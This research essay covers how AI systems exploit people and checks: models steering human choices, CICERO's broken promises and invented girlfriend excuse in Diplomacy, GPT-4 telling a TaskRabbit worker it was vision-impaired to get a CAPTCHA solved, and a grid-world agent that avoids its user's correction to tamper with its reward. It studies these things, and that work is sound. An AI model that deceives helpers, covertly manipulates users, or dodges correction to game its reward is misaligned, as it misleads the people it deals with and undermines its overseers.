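In *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the two-option and trust tasks with language models in place of people and trained separate adversaries for each model. The language models are now several generations old.

| Participant | Target choices without the adversary | Target choices with the adversary | Selfish adversary's earnings in the trust game |
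|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% (assumed) | 70% | 273 units |
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% | 377 units |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% | less than GPT-4 earned |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38% | 94% | 205 units (Gemini earned 224) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% | less than DeepSeek-V3 earned |

In the two-option task, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 were much easier to steer than people. They explored briefly, settled on whichever option had been rewarded, and rarely switched when the rewards stopped. GPT-3.5 switched more often, which made it harder to keep on the target option.

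The trust game produced almost the opposite ranking. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested so little that the selfish adversary could not get ahead of them, while GPT-3.5 kept investing despite poor repayments. But GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 also invested little with the fair adversary, so both sides earned less. A model's resistance to exploitation in one game is therefore weak evidence of its resistance in another.

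### Higher stakes and less control

The participants in the Dezfouli experiments were online workers who received 40 cents, plus a cent for each reward in the two-option task or each unit earned in the trust game. People with more to lose might explore more or look harder for a pattern. The researchers didn't warn any participants about the adversary's aim, so the experiments can't show whether a warning would help. In the two-option task, the adversary decided every reward. Real services rarely have that much control, but they and developers who train AI models on user approval can have far more data than the records of 484 people.

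*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested an adversary that controlled only its own answers. In the study, 75 university students played a trivia game in person in 25 teams of three, and each team had an AI assistant. In every round, team members divided influence points among themselves and the assistant, and the team scored the points it had given to whoever was right. The assistant answered honestly for ten rounds, with 75% accuracy. For the other 15, it used a model of how the team's trust would change to decide when to give a wrong answer. When it lied, it gave the same wrong answer as the team's most accurate player so far, if that player was wrong.

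Scores fell significantly when the assistant used a neural network fitted to people's behaviour. They also fell when it used a simpler psychological model of trust, but that drop could have been chance. The students saw the correct answer after every round and learned to distrust the assistant, but only after much of the drop in their scores. The main comparison is between earlier and later rounds, so tiredness could account for some of the fall, though it would not easily explain why teams facing the neural network did worse than those facing the simpler model.

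Language models can also steer people through conversation. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 233 people made financial and emotional decisions with help from a chat agent. People whose agent was instructed to influence them covertly were significantly more likely to move towards harmful options than those with a neutral agent.

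*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of experiments, with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro discussed public policy, finance or health with them while pursuing a covert goal. In one condition, the researchers told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A control group read cards that also favoured one side.

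The model could change people's beliefs and behavior, including in tasks that involved money, though the results differed between subjects and countries. Some of these changes may be due to ordinary persuasion. The researchers in both studies told the models to steer people, so the results show what the models can do under instruction, but not how often they would try it for their own ends.

Akbulut and colleagues also found that how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. Counting such tactics could therefore miss the most influential conversations, much as checking the number of rewards would have found no problem in any session of the two-option task.

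## Bridge and Diplomacy: one game restricts communication, the other depends on it

The adversaries in the laboratory games influenced people through timing, which the rules of those tasks did not regulate. The laws of bridge do regulate timing, along with tone of voice and gesture, because partners could use them to tell each other about their cards. Diplomacy, by contrast, lets players say whatever they like to each other between moves.

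### What bridge partners may tell each other

Bridge is a card game for two pairs. Each of the four players holds 13 cards hidden from everyone else, including their partner. The players first hold an auction, in which they take turns to make calls, such as a bid or a pass. The auction settles how many tricks one side will try to win and which suit will be trumps. That side then tries to win those tricks while the other pair tries to stop them. Partners do better if they know each other's cards, so much of the skill lies in conveying what they hold through the calls they make and the cards they play.

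*Law 73* (2024) of the international laws of bridge allows partners to communicate only through calls and plays, which they must make without special emphasis and without deliberate haste or hesitation. The way a player passes, for example, can reveal information about their hand. Someone with a poor hand passes at once, while someone whose hand is almost good enough to bid may think for ten seconds first. Both make the same call, but a partner who notices the delay can tell the two hands apart. A doubtful tone, a frown or a pointed question can reveal just as much.

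Players need time to think, so the law doesn't punish unintended hesitation but restricts who can use the information it gives. Opponents may draw conclusions from a pause at their own risk, but the hesitating player's partner must "carefully avoid taking advantage". According to *2017 Duplicate Laws By The Numbers*, a club's summary, this means choosing from the logical alternatives that the pause did not suggest.

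The World Bridge Federation Laws Committee's *Commentary on the 2017 Laws of Duplicate Bridge* (2019), written for the directors who settle disputes, gives an example of a hesitation that conveys information. North bids four hearts, East passes after a long hesitation, and West then bids four spades. The slow pass suggests that East nearly bid, which makes West's bid safer. If the director rules against the bid, East and West get the score they could have expected without it. Directors who need other players' opinions should ask at least five people of a similar standard.

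When a director adjusts the score, the players who were caught end up where honest play would have left them, and those who weren't caught keep their advantage, so the adjustment alone deters nobody. Directors can also add a penalty, and the 2017 laws call prearranged signals between partners "the gravest possible offense".

Bridge players may mislead their opponents through their choice of call or card, much as a chess player sets a trap, but not through their manner, for example by hesitating when they have only one card they can play. The director can adjust the score if the player had no bridge reason for the pause and could have known that it might help. Nobody has to prove intent, which should make this rule easier to enforce than FIDE's ban on distracting an opponent.

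### What the equipment hides

Tournaments also use equipment that stops some of this information from reaching the partner at all.

Bidding boxes contain a printed card for each call, so players no longer speak their bids and their tone of voice can't reveal anything. But a player who reaches for one card and then takes another reveals doubt. The *Bidding Box Procedures without Screens* therefore ask players not to touch the cards until they have decided, and to lay them out in a neat overlapping row. Even with the boxes, players can reveal information by how quickly or slowly they bid.

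A screen stands diagonally across the table, so each player sees one opponent but not their partner. The players slide their bidding cards underneath on a tray. Cohen (2009) explains in *Bidding Screens* that players also write down the meaning of unusual bids for the opponent beside them, so they never learn whether their partner understood a bid in the same way. The screen only partly hides how long players take to bid. If the tray comes back late, someone on the other side was thinking, but it may have been the opponent rather than the player's partner. The American *Special Conditions to the use of Bidding Boxes and Screens* (2019) let the opponent beside the player who leads the first card wait up to 15 seconds before opening the screen, which obscures how long the leader took.

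Duplicated deals mainly remove luck. Under the World Bridge Federation's *The Laws of Duplicate Bridge 2017* (2017), each hand goes into its own pocket of a holder called a board. Other tables then play the same cards, and each pair's result depends on how it did compared with other pairs who held the same hands. This doesn't stop information from leaking between partners, and it lets information leak between tables, because anyone who has played a board knows where the cards are. The order of the cards in a pocket could also show how someone played them, so players must mix their cards before putting them back.

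### The angle of a card

The screen opens after the first lead so that everyone can see the cards. In 2015, Maaijke Mevius, a Dutch amateur, studied videos of the 2014 European Championships and noticed that Fulvio Fantoni and Claudio Nunes, two professionals who played for Monaco, sometimes put the first card down vertically and sometimes horizontally. She suspected that a vertical card meant the leader held an ace, king or queen in that suit that the others couldn't see.

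Kit Woolsey, a professional player, tested a slightly broader version of her idea and found that it predicted 82 of 85 leads. The European Bridge League then asked statisticians to examine the evidence. One of them, Nicolas Hammond, classified 112 leads from all 13 of the pair's matches. The Court of Arbitration for Sport, in *Fulvio Fantoni & Claudio Nunes v. European Bridge League* (2018), gives his counts:

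| | Vertical lead | Horizontal lead |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen ace, king or queen in the suit | 42 | 3 |
| None | 5 | 62 |

Suppose the angle had nothing to do with the cards. The 47 vertical leads would then be like 47 balls drawn at random from an urn containing 45 blue balls and 67 red ones. The chance of drawing exactly 42 blue balls is

C(45, 42) × C(67, 5) / C(112, 47) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻²¹

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

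The players' experts replied that a pattern found by searching through data will always fit that data. One of them, Miguel Angel Canela, presented another code that he said also fitted, based on an odd mixture of aces, fours, kings and five-card suits without a jack. Testing the original code on fresh data answers this objection. Mevius had worked from six matches, which left seven others. From those seven, the league excluded three leads from single-card suits and one that the player had turned. All 27 remaining vertical leads came with a high card, and none of the 32 horizontal ones did. By the same formula, the chance of that is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

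Marjolaine Viret, another of the players' experts, warned against the prosecutor's fallacy, which is treating the probability of the evidence if someone is innocent as the probability that they are innocent given the evidence. She was right about the logic, but when the probabilities are this small, even a very strong presumption of innocence doesn't make chance a plausible explanation. The numbers don't rule out a cause other than chance or cheating, but the league said the players had never offered one.

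### One pair, several verdicts

In July 2016, the European Bridge League banned both men from its events for five years and barred them from playing together for life. In January 2018, a majority of the court's panel set that decision aside. The majority said the league had failed to prove this particular code, but that the ruling did not mean the players were innocent.

The majority pointed out that at least 15 cards lay at an angle that could have confused a partner, and that eight leads contradicted the code. They also thought the code clashed with the pair's legal system of leads, which counted the jack as a high card. A bridge expert for the players had studied more than 50 hands. He thought the code could not apply in 21 of them, and that in five the pair's play made no sense if they had the code's information.

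The eight errors are a weak objection, because the signal would have been extremely useful despite them. Before seeing the card's angle, a partner would put the chance of an unseen high card at 45 in 112, or 40%. A vertical lead raises that to 89%, and a horizontal one lowers it to 5%. Few cards were truly ambiguous. The players' own expert measured 74 of 113 within ten degrees of vertical or horizontal, and none between 40 and 50 degrees. The hands that the pair played against the code are harder to dismiss. The league's expert suggested that they may have wanted to avoid detection, but that could explain any play.

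Other authorities reached different decisions. The Italian federation's three-year suspension was cancelled after the court's ruling, according to the Neapolitan Club, a bridge news site. The European league chose not to appeal, but its president announced in the Neapolitan Club's *EBL President speaks about Fantoni and Nunes' Case* that it would not admit either player before April 2019. The American league had banned the pair for life, and de Botton (2018) reported in *Bridge* that it stood by its decision. The American case involved a different code, which combined noises with the spacing of the bidding cards.

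In a related case, the German pair Piekarek and Smirnov admitted cheating. The European league told the court that they had seen it as the only way to compete with other pairs who cheated. The incentive makes sense, because a pair whose rivals cheat is less likely to win honestly and so can gain more by cheating too.

The 2017 laws require cards with symmetrical backs, so a player can't signal by turning a card upside down, but can still lay it sideways. A larger change took effect in January 2024, under the World Bridge Federation's *Changes to the 2017 Laws of Duplicate Bridge* (2023). Law 89 now allows statistical analysis to establish a charge. A significant correlation between a player's manner and their cards can be grounds for finding wrongdoing, whatever the partner did and whether or not the pair gained. Under that wording, the hands that troubled the court would matter much less.

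### How CICERO combined planning with talk

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 supply centres. Anyone who controls 18 wins outright. All players submit orders to their armies and fleets at the same moment. An attack needs more support than the defence has, so players depend on each other's help. Before each turn they negotiate in private, on any subject, and no agreement is binding. Promising to help a neighbour and then attacking them is therefore ordinary play rather than cheating.

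*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown et al., 2022) describes CICERO, a program Meta built to play with people. A language model trained on about 40,000 online games writes its messages, while a separate planner chooses its moves. The planner controls the messages through "intents", sets of planned moves for CICERO and the player it is addressing.

To predict what another player i will do, the planner assumes that they choose a policy π_i (a probability for each possible set of orders) that maximises

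u_i(π_i) − λ D(π_i ‖ τ_i)

Here u_i is the result the player can expect, and τ_i is what people have tended to do in similar positions after similar conversations. D measures how far the policy departs from τ_i, and λ sets how much that departure counts. If a neighbour promises to retreat, τ_i shifts towards retreating. But if the neighbour would gain a lot by attacking, the first term can still make an attack the more likely prediction.

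CICERO then picks its own best response, with a small bonus for moves that fit its earlier messages. It also selects whichever of the other player's plausible moves would help CICERO most. The language model writes a message to match both sets of moves. CICERO replans every time it sends or receives a message, and plays its latest plan at the end of the turn.

In 2022, CICERO played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Its opponents didn't know they were facing a program. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) explains that in earlier tests where players couldn't talk, some had tried to find the program so that they could attack it.

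### Whether CICERO was honest

Meta's researchers took several steps to keep CICERO's messages consistent with its moves. They labelled the training messages with intents, using a model trained only on conversations in which players seemed to be telling the truth. During play, CICERO based each message on the move it actually planned for that turn. A filter then looked for messages that contradicted the plan, and caught 65% of them in a test. Another filter protected CICERO's interests rather than its honesty by blocking messages that would hurt its prospects, such as one telling a victim where it was about to attack.

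Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that the program was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", but acknowledged that it sometimes contradicted its plans. Meta AI (2022) similarly said that it told other players its plans and proposed moves that fitted well with theirs.

Park and colleagues disputed this in *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behavior by AI systems. They accused CICERO of premeditated deception in a game where, playing as France, it made a commitment that they argue it never intended to keep. In another game, as Austria, it agreed not to attack Russia and later did. After a technical fault took CICERO offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it made up an excuse about a girlfriend.

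The attack on Russia is consistent with Meta's safeguards, which tied each message to the current plan but let the plan change afterwards. A promise could therefore be sincere and still be unreliable. But if CICERO, playing as France, was already planning to break its promise when it gave it, the safeguards failed. The two sides also seem to mean different things by honesty. Meta's researchers focused on whether a message matched the plan at the time, while Park and colleagues focused on whether players could rely on it.

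The girlfriend excuse is a different kind of problem, because CICERO's intents covered only moves and the excuse wasn't about a move. It helped CICERO pass as a person, which was useful if players might attack a program.

### How much of the success came from talk

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes 180 games between copies of CICERO. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages. Some sent full natural language, some could discuss only game actions, and some sent random messages from old games. Copies using the best form of communication gained 0.2 more supply centres than those sending random messages, with a margin of error that included zero. Copies playing as France gained 2.8 more supply centres than those playing as Russia.

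They also organised 24 games between CICERO and people who knew that programs were taking part. CICERO won 20, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good. A better comparison is the average number of centres that people and CICERO held when playing the same power. CICERO averaged more with all seven powers, from 7.9 against 1.0 as Austria to 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy.

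Before each round of talks, players recorded the moves they planned. The researchers counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient then made a suggested move that hadn't been in their plan.

| Sender and recipient | Messages that broke a commitment | Persuasion attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to CICERO | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| CICERO to person | 0.8% | 10.9% |
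| CICERO to CICERO | 0.6% | 7.0% |

CICERO was about half as persuasive as people were with other people. It also seems to have kept its word more often than people did, but the software used to detect broken commitments was wrong about half the time when it flagged one, and it counted honest changes of plan as broken commitments.

People nevertheless suspected CICERO of lying in 14.4% of its messages, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. By their own account, they told CICERO 273 lies (about 5% of the messages it received) and each other 45 (about 2%). Wongkamjan and colleagues think people lied to CICERO more because they expected it not to hold grudges.

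Meta's work on Diplomacy without talk also suggests that strong play came mostly from planning. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Zijlstra, an expert player and one of CICERO's developers, recalls facing Diplodocus, Meta's program for that version. It moved into one of his home centres early, which experienced players often treat as an act of war, and still ended the game in an extremely strong position.

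### Language models at the table

General language models can now play the full game without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that describes the position in text. The descriptions are clear enough that a fairly small model, with 24 billion parameters, can finish matches reliably, though larger models played best.

*SPIN-Bench* (2025) reports that in Diplomacy, OpenAI's o1, a strong planner, gave worse orders and held fewer supply centres when it could negotiate, while DeepSeek's R1 was largely unaffected. The models' messages nearly always matched their stated objectives, and most of the deals they proposed would have benefited both sides. They often failed to change their approach after a betrayal. These models date from late 2024 and early 2025, so their lack of guile is weak evidence about current models.

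*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) points out that much of the research on language models looks at who wins and neglects how the models negotiate. It uses a language model to label the tactics in each conversation and compares those tactics with success in the game. Some recent studies have no human players. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.6 play all seven states in a variant set in ancient China. Such games can't show how well a model would persuade or deceive a person.

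### What the rules of Diplomacy leave out

Diplomacy allows players to talk, but not everything they say is part of the game. "Support me or I will attack you" is a threat that a player can carry out on the board. A threat to publish an opponent's private messages can be made in the same conversation, but it relies on harm outside the game. Offering money or help in a later tournament in return for support likewise relies on rewards outside the game. The scoring counts supply centres however a player obtained them, so a bought ally is as useful as a persuaded one.

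CICERO had little scope to make such offers. Its planner could represent only moves in the game, the website automatically removed personal details from the conversations it was given, and another filter discouraged off-topic messages. Players also couldn't see each other's usernames, which made it harder to collect a favour owed from an earlier game. These limits were incomplete, since the girlfriend excuse got past them. A general language model has no planner restricting it to moves and could make any offer or threat that its training and instructions don't prevent.

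Organisers might try to detect outside deals as bridge officials detect hidden signals, by looking for behaviour that has no explanation within the game. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) checks for lies within the game in a similar way, by comparing the moves a message proposes with those CICERO's planner predicts. Bribery would be harder to identify. A player who sacrifices their own position for a neighbour may have taken money, but may also have believed a lie or wanted revenge on someone else, both of which the rules allow.

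## CAPTCHAs: a test against machines that people can be hired to pass

A CAPTCHA is a distorted word or picture puzzle that a website shows its visitors to keep out automated programs. Paying people to solve CAPTCHAs for someone else has been an ordinary business for about twenty years.

### A test built on an unsolved problem

In November 1999, the website Slashdot ran a poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own program. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000. In their 2003 paper *CAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues used the poll to show why a website's operators might want to admit only people. They defined a CAPTCHA as a program that generates and grades tests that most people can pass but current computer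 programs can't.

Nobody can prove that a program will never pass such a test. The human brain passes it, they pointed out, and they counted the brain as a program. So they borrowed a method from cryptography. Cryptographers show that anyone who broke a code could also solve a problem that has long defeated experts, such as factoring a very large number quickly. Von Ahn and colleagues used a problem in AI instead. A test qualifies as a CAPTCHA if it meets two conditions:

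1. At least a fraction α of people pass it with probability greater than β.
2. Any program that passes it with probability greater than η would, with some additional software, solve a hard AI problem.

"Hard" means no existing program solves the problem and researchers in the field agree that writing one would be difficult. With a distorted word, the problem is to recover the word from the image. The designers expected to benefit either way, since the test would keep programs out until someone solved a useful problem in machine vision.

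The test doesn't have to be perfect, because repeating it can widen any gap between people and programs. If the best program passes 10% of the time, a site that requires two passes in a row admits it only 1% of the time.

This definition has only two parties, a tester and a "prover" who answers. But a website's operator wants to know who will use the account afterwards, so the test also relies on the unstated assumption that whoever solves the puzzle is the party seeking access. A program can break that assumption by sending the picture to a person and typing in their reply. It then passes as often as people do without solving any problem in AI. Repeating the test doesn't help either, because the hired person can pass again just as easily for a second fee.

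### The market for solutions

By 2010, solving CAPTCHAs for pay was a competitive industry. For *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues bought solutions from eight services and signed up as workers. A customer's software sent a picture to a service, which showed it to a worker and returned the answer. The median wait was 14 seconds, and at most of the services 86–89% of answers were correct. The researchers estimated that the industry could solve around a million CAPTCHAs a day.

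Anyone who could type could do the work, so wages fell quickly. Advertisements in 2007 offered workers up to $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs. By mid-2009 a typical offer was $1, and in 2010 some workers earned 50 cents. Customers paid from $1 to $20 per thousand. The researchers submitted puzzles in 21 languages to find out where the workers lived, and the results pointed mainly to China, India and Russia.

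Software solvers struggled to compete with hired workers on cost. The owner of one service had tried automated solving and called it "a big waste of time". Motoyama and colleagues considered a program that cost $10,000 to write and solved 30% of puzzles. The same money would buy 20 million correct answers from workers at 50 cents per thousand, and the program would need over 65 million attempts to match them. Websites usually changed their puzzles long before a program could make that many attempts.

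CAPTCHAs therefore still distinguished people from programs, but they no longer kept programs out of websites. Motoyama and colleagues argued that their remaining value was economic. They cited an estimate that a spam email earned about $0.00001. At $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs, each new email account cost a spammer a tenth of a cent, so the spammer had to send about 100 messages from it to break even, and lost money if the email provider closed it sooner. The estimate came from a single study of a different kind of spam, but the reasoning holds for any abuse that earns little per account.

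### What GPT-4 did on TaskRabbit

The customers of these services were people using software, but in a test that became public in March 2023, an AI model did the hiring. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, ARC Evals, which later became METR, tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. OpenAI published a few lines about one run, and ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* later gave a much fuller transcript.

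The evaluators told the model in its instructions that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs because it couldn't process images. Its goal was to use 2Captcha, a solving service, but opening an account there required solving a CAPTCHA. Its task was therefore to hire a person to open the account and send it the login details. The evaluators supplied an account on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, along with a fake name, Mary Brown, and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no browser, so a researcher carried out its commands by hand and described each page to it in text.

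GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account. That completed the task. The model then tried to check that the account worked, and found another CAPTCHA on the login page. It planned to delegate this to another copy of itself, but the researcher replaced its reasoning with the observation that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model went back to the worker, sent a screenshot and entered the answer, but another CAPTCHA appeared.

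The worker now asked, with a laughing reaction, whether GPT-4 was a robot that couldn't solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 reasoned that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the next picture too, and the model left a five-star review and a 10% tip. By the time it returned to the login page, the CAPTCHA had expired. The researcher didn't want to trouble the worker again and ended the run.

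### What the press got wrong and what survives

A forum thread called *Is AI Training Itself a Recipe for Errors?* quotes the lines that OpenAI published, which cover only the exchange about the robot. They don't mention the debit card, the researcher acting as browser or the hint. Press accounts filled these gaps with mistakes. Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be 'Vision-Impaired' Human* said the lie persuaded the worker to take the job, but the worker had already finished the original job by then. Futurism wrongly reported that someone had prompted the model to hide that it was a robot, perhaps because it misread OpenAI's statement that the model was "prompted to reason out loud". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, lists the episode as *Incident 498*, under a title saying that GPT-4 reportedly posed as a blind person to convince someone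 to complete the CAPTCHA.

The blog post *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* uses the transcript to challenge these accounts. It points out that the model had done what the evaluators asked before it told any lie, that the researcher then pushed it to continue, and that the final login failed. A companion post, *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's objection that the model had a great deal of human help. It also claims that the evaluators directed GPT-4 to log in, but the transcript shows that the model itself chose to check the account and the researcher stepped in only once it was stuck. ARC Evals acknowledges the help and says it wanted to explore abilities just beyond the model's reach.

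The critics are right that GPT-4 did not work out for itself how to get past a CAPTCHA. The evaluators supplied the idea of hiring someone, as well as the website, the money and the suggestion to ask the worker again.

However, the model appears to have come up with the lie itself. The published transcript contains no instruction to deceive anyone, although the evaluators withheld the exact wording of some prompts, and the name Mary Brown gave the model a human identity to maintain. It may not have needed to lie, since the worker seemed to be joking and might have helped a robot anyway. The run is good evidence that a model could deceive a helper without being told to, but one run isn't enough to estimate how often it would.

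The GPT-4 example is also weak evidence about whether a model will look for human help when it can't succeed honestly. GPT-4 couldn't read the pictures itself, which is when outside help is most useful, but it didn't have to look for that help.

The evaluators later gave agents much less help. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reports 48 runs in which overseers generally intervened only to override refusals, simulate risky actions or fix faulty tools. In the one exception, an overseer closed a browsing session that had run into a CAPTCHA. The agent tried other approaches and failed.

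### How well models solve the puzzles now

GPT-4 needed the worker because it couldn't see the puzzle. Current models can, and on older types of puzzle they often need no help. In *COGNITION* (2025), models solved an average of 42.3% of CAPTCHAs on the first attempt. Many sites allow several attempts, which helps a program considerably. If it solves a puzzle with probability p, its chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts is

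1 − (1 − p)³

This gives 78% when p is 0.4 and 94% when p is 0.6. Success rates on some types of puzzle remained below 20%. *AgentBay* (2025), which describes a platform where a person can take over from an agent, reports a 36% failure rate on CAPTCHAs in tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Models' results on CAPTCHAs improved during 2026. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and GPT-5.4 70%, while the weakest model solved 9%. Scores fell when the test also checked whether the agent's clicks and drags were consistent with properly solving the puzzle.

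Designers can still invent puzzles that separate people from models. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, found that leading models passed older logic puzzles 80–100% of the time but mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time on 27 new types. Many of the new puzzles require the solver to follow something over several steps or to move objects precisely.

The most recent results are in *TuringSpace* (November 2026). Ding, Zhai and colleagues built 125 spatial tasks, such as moving a sofa around a corner, and tested each solver on three versions of each.

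| Solver | Average success rate | Tasks solved in all three versions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 57.9% | 32.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.5% | 22.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 32.0% | 7.2% |

In theory, a site could widen the gap between people and machines by setting several puzzles, as von Ahn and colleagues proposed. If it set 30 of these puzzles and required 26 correct answers, about 97% of people would pass and GPT-6 Astra would pass about 8% of the time, assuming that every attempt was independent and had the average success rate. But people took 33 seconds per puzzle, so the test would last more than 16 minutes, and few visitors would put up with that.

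The gap may also close quickly. The software that generates these puzzles also produces their solutions, so it can generate training data. Ding and colleagues trained a small model on 55,000 solved examples, and its success rate rose from 1.6% to 33.1%, slightly above the much larger Kimi K3's. Von Ahn and colleagues wanted the code of every CAPTCHA to be public, with only its random choices kept secret, but today that would let attackers generate unlimited training data.

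General models also weaken the economic argument of 2010, because one model can attempt many kinds of puzzle without anyone paying to develop a solver for each. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested seven commercial solving services, which charged between 10 cents and $5 per thousand CAPTCHAs and had a 100% success rate against defences that relied on puzzles. Such services now often combine human workers with software, and earlier research they cite found that AI solvers rival the workers. An agent facing an ordinary puzzle therefore needs human help less than GPT-4 did.

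### Agents that hire people openly

AI agents can now hire people through RentAHuman, a marketplace built for this purpose. People list their skills, set an hourly rate and apply for jobs, and an agent decides whether to accept them. We Got This Covered describes one worker who struggled to find work and finally got a job delivering flowers to Anthropic as thanks for creating Claude. The worker, who would be paid only after posting about the job on social media, decided it was a marketing ploy and dropped it. The agent then sent incessant reminders.

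One person's experience can't show how often agents hire people, but this job looks more like promotion than real demand for labour. Getting CAPTCHAs solved through the site would also be expensive. The $20 that GPT-4 offered its worker would buy at least 4,000 solutions from the services that Ousat and colleagues tested.

A marketplace like this removes the reason for GPT-4's lie, because its workers expect to be working for an AI agent. But the agent can still hire them to pass a test meant to keep machines out.

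### From puzzles to credentials

Many websites have stopped relying on puzzles and instead score each visitor in the background, using signals from the browser, the account and the visitor's behaviour. Ousat and colleagues found 35,786 popular sites that used one of four major defences, and 67% of those used a system that only gives a score. The solving services succeeded against that system just 23% of the time, because there was no puzzle for them to solve.

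Agents did better when they presented a browser and account that the system already trusted. Once the researchers had established that trust, other agents could use it at no measurable extra cost per attempt. Ousat and colleagues see this problem as inherent, because ordinary people must be able to produce these signals of trust without effort, so attackers can acquire them as well.

Device attestation offers stronger evidence. A protected chip in the phone or computer holds a secret key. At a website's request, the chip signs a statement that the device is genuine and running approved software. This makes it harder for one server to imitate a thousand phones, but the signature is the same whether a person or an agent is operating the phone.

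Proof of personhood is meant to show that each account belongs to a different person. An issuer checks once that an applicant is a real person who hasn't enrolled before, perhaps by meeting them, examining their documents or scanning their irises. The issuer then gives the applicant a credential, usually a cryptographic key. With suitable cryptography, the holder can prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing their name, and the website can still refuse a second account from the same person.

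But the website checks the key and has no way to check who is using it. Someone who enrolled honestly can sell the key, lend their phone or approve requests for a fee. The scheme therefore relies on much the same assumption as the original CAPTCHA, that the person who enrolled is the one now seeking access. Requiring a new face scan at every login would make a sold key useless by itself, but the buyer could pay the holder to do the scans.

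Credentials do make abuse harder to scale. A worker who takes 13 seconds per CAPTCHA can solve about 2,200 in an eight-hour day, and each solution might open another account. If a site uses credentials to limit each person to one account, opening 2,200 accounts requires 2,200 willing people. Those people also risk losing their credentials if the issuer can cancel them for misuse. But the issuer must trace the misuse to the credential's holder, which strong privacy protections make difficult, and a person who seldom goes online may sell their credential for very little.

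Websites also have to decide when people may lend their identity to a machine. Someone who asks an agent to book a train ticket is doing this for a legitimate purpose, but a rule that only people may proceed would block the agent. A site might do better to require a person to take responsibility for each agent and to limit how many agents one person can send.

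## Reward from users: when the person supplies the score

Chatbot users often decide how well the chatbot did, whereas someone who solves a CAPTCHA for an agent only helps it past an obstacle. Users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some companies train the chatbot to get more thumbs-up and fewer thumbs-down. The chatbot can then raise its score by serving users better, or by finding replies that please them without doing them any good.

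### Why theory keeps the reward out of reach

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, which affects the next state. A reward function turns that state into a number, and the agent is trained to maximize the total.

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook places the reward function outside the agent, even when the reward is computed inside the agent's body. They explain in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that the reward defines the agent's task, so it must be beyond the agent's "ability to change arbitrarily".

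That "must" is a requirement for designers. In a chess program, they can meet it with a few lines of code that recognise checkmate. When a user supplies the reward, the user calculates it in their head after reading what the agent wrote. The agent's words affect how useful the answer is, but they also affect what the user believes, feels and notices before scoring it.

### Rocks and diamonds

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a small grid game to show what can happen when an agent has access to its own reward function. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around the grid. The user wants diamonds in the goal area and no rocks there, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the area minus the number of rocks.

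The agent doesn't receive that number. A program calculates its observed reward from two stored values:

observed reward = v_diamond × (diamonds in goal area) + v_rock × (rocks in goal area)

Each value is either +1 or −1 and sits on a tile of the grid. When the agent stands on one of these tiles, the value there changes sign. Another tile represents the user, who sets v_diamond to +1 and v_rock to −1 whenever the agent visits that tile.

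The values start the wrong way round, so the program rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The designer expects the agent to visit the user, receive the correction and collect diamonds. An agent that maximises its observed reward has a better plan:

1. It avoids the user, who would change v_rock to −1.
2. It steps once on the diamond tile, which changes v_diamond to +1. The value for rocks is already +1.
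3. It pushes both rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

With just one diamond and one rock, the possible results at each step are:

| What the agent does | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Visits the user and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and collects the rock | 1 | −1 |
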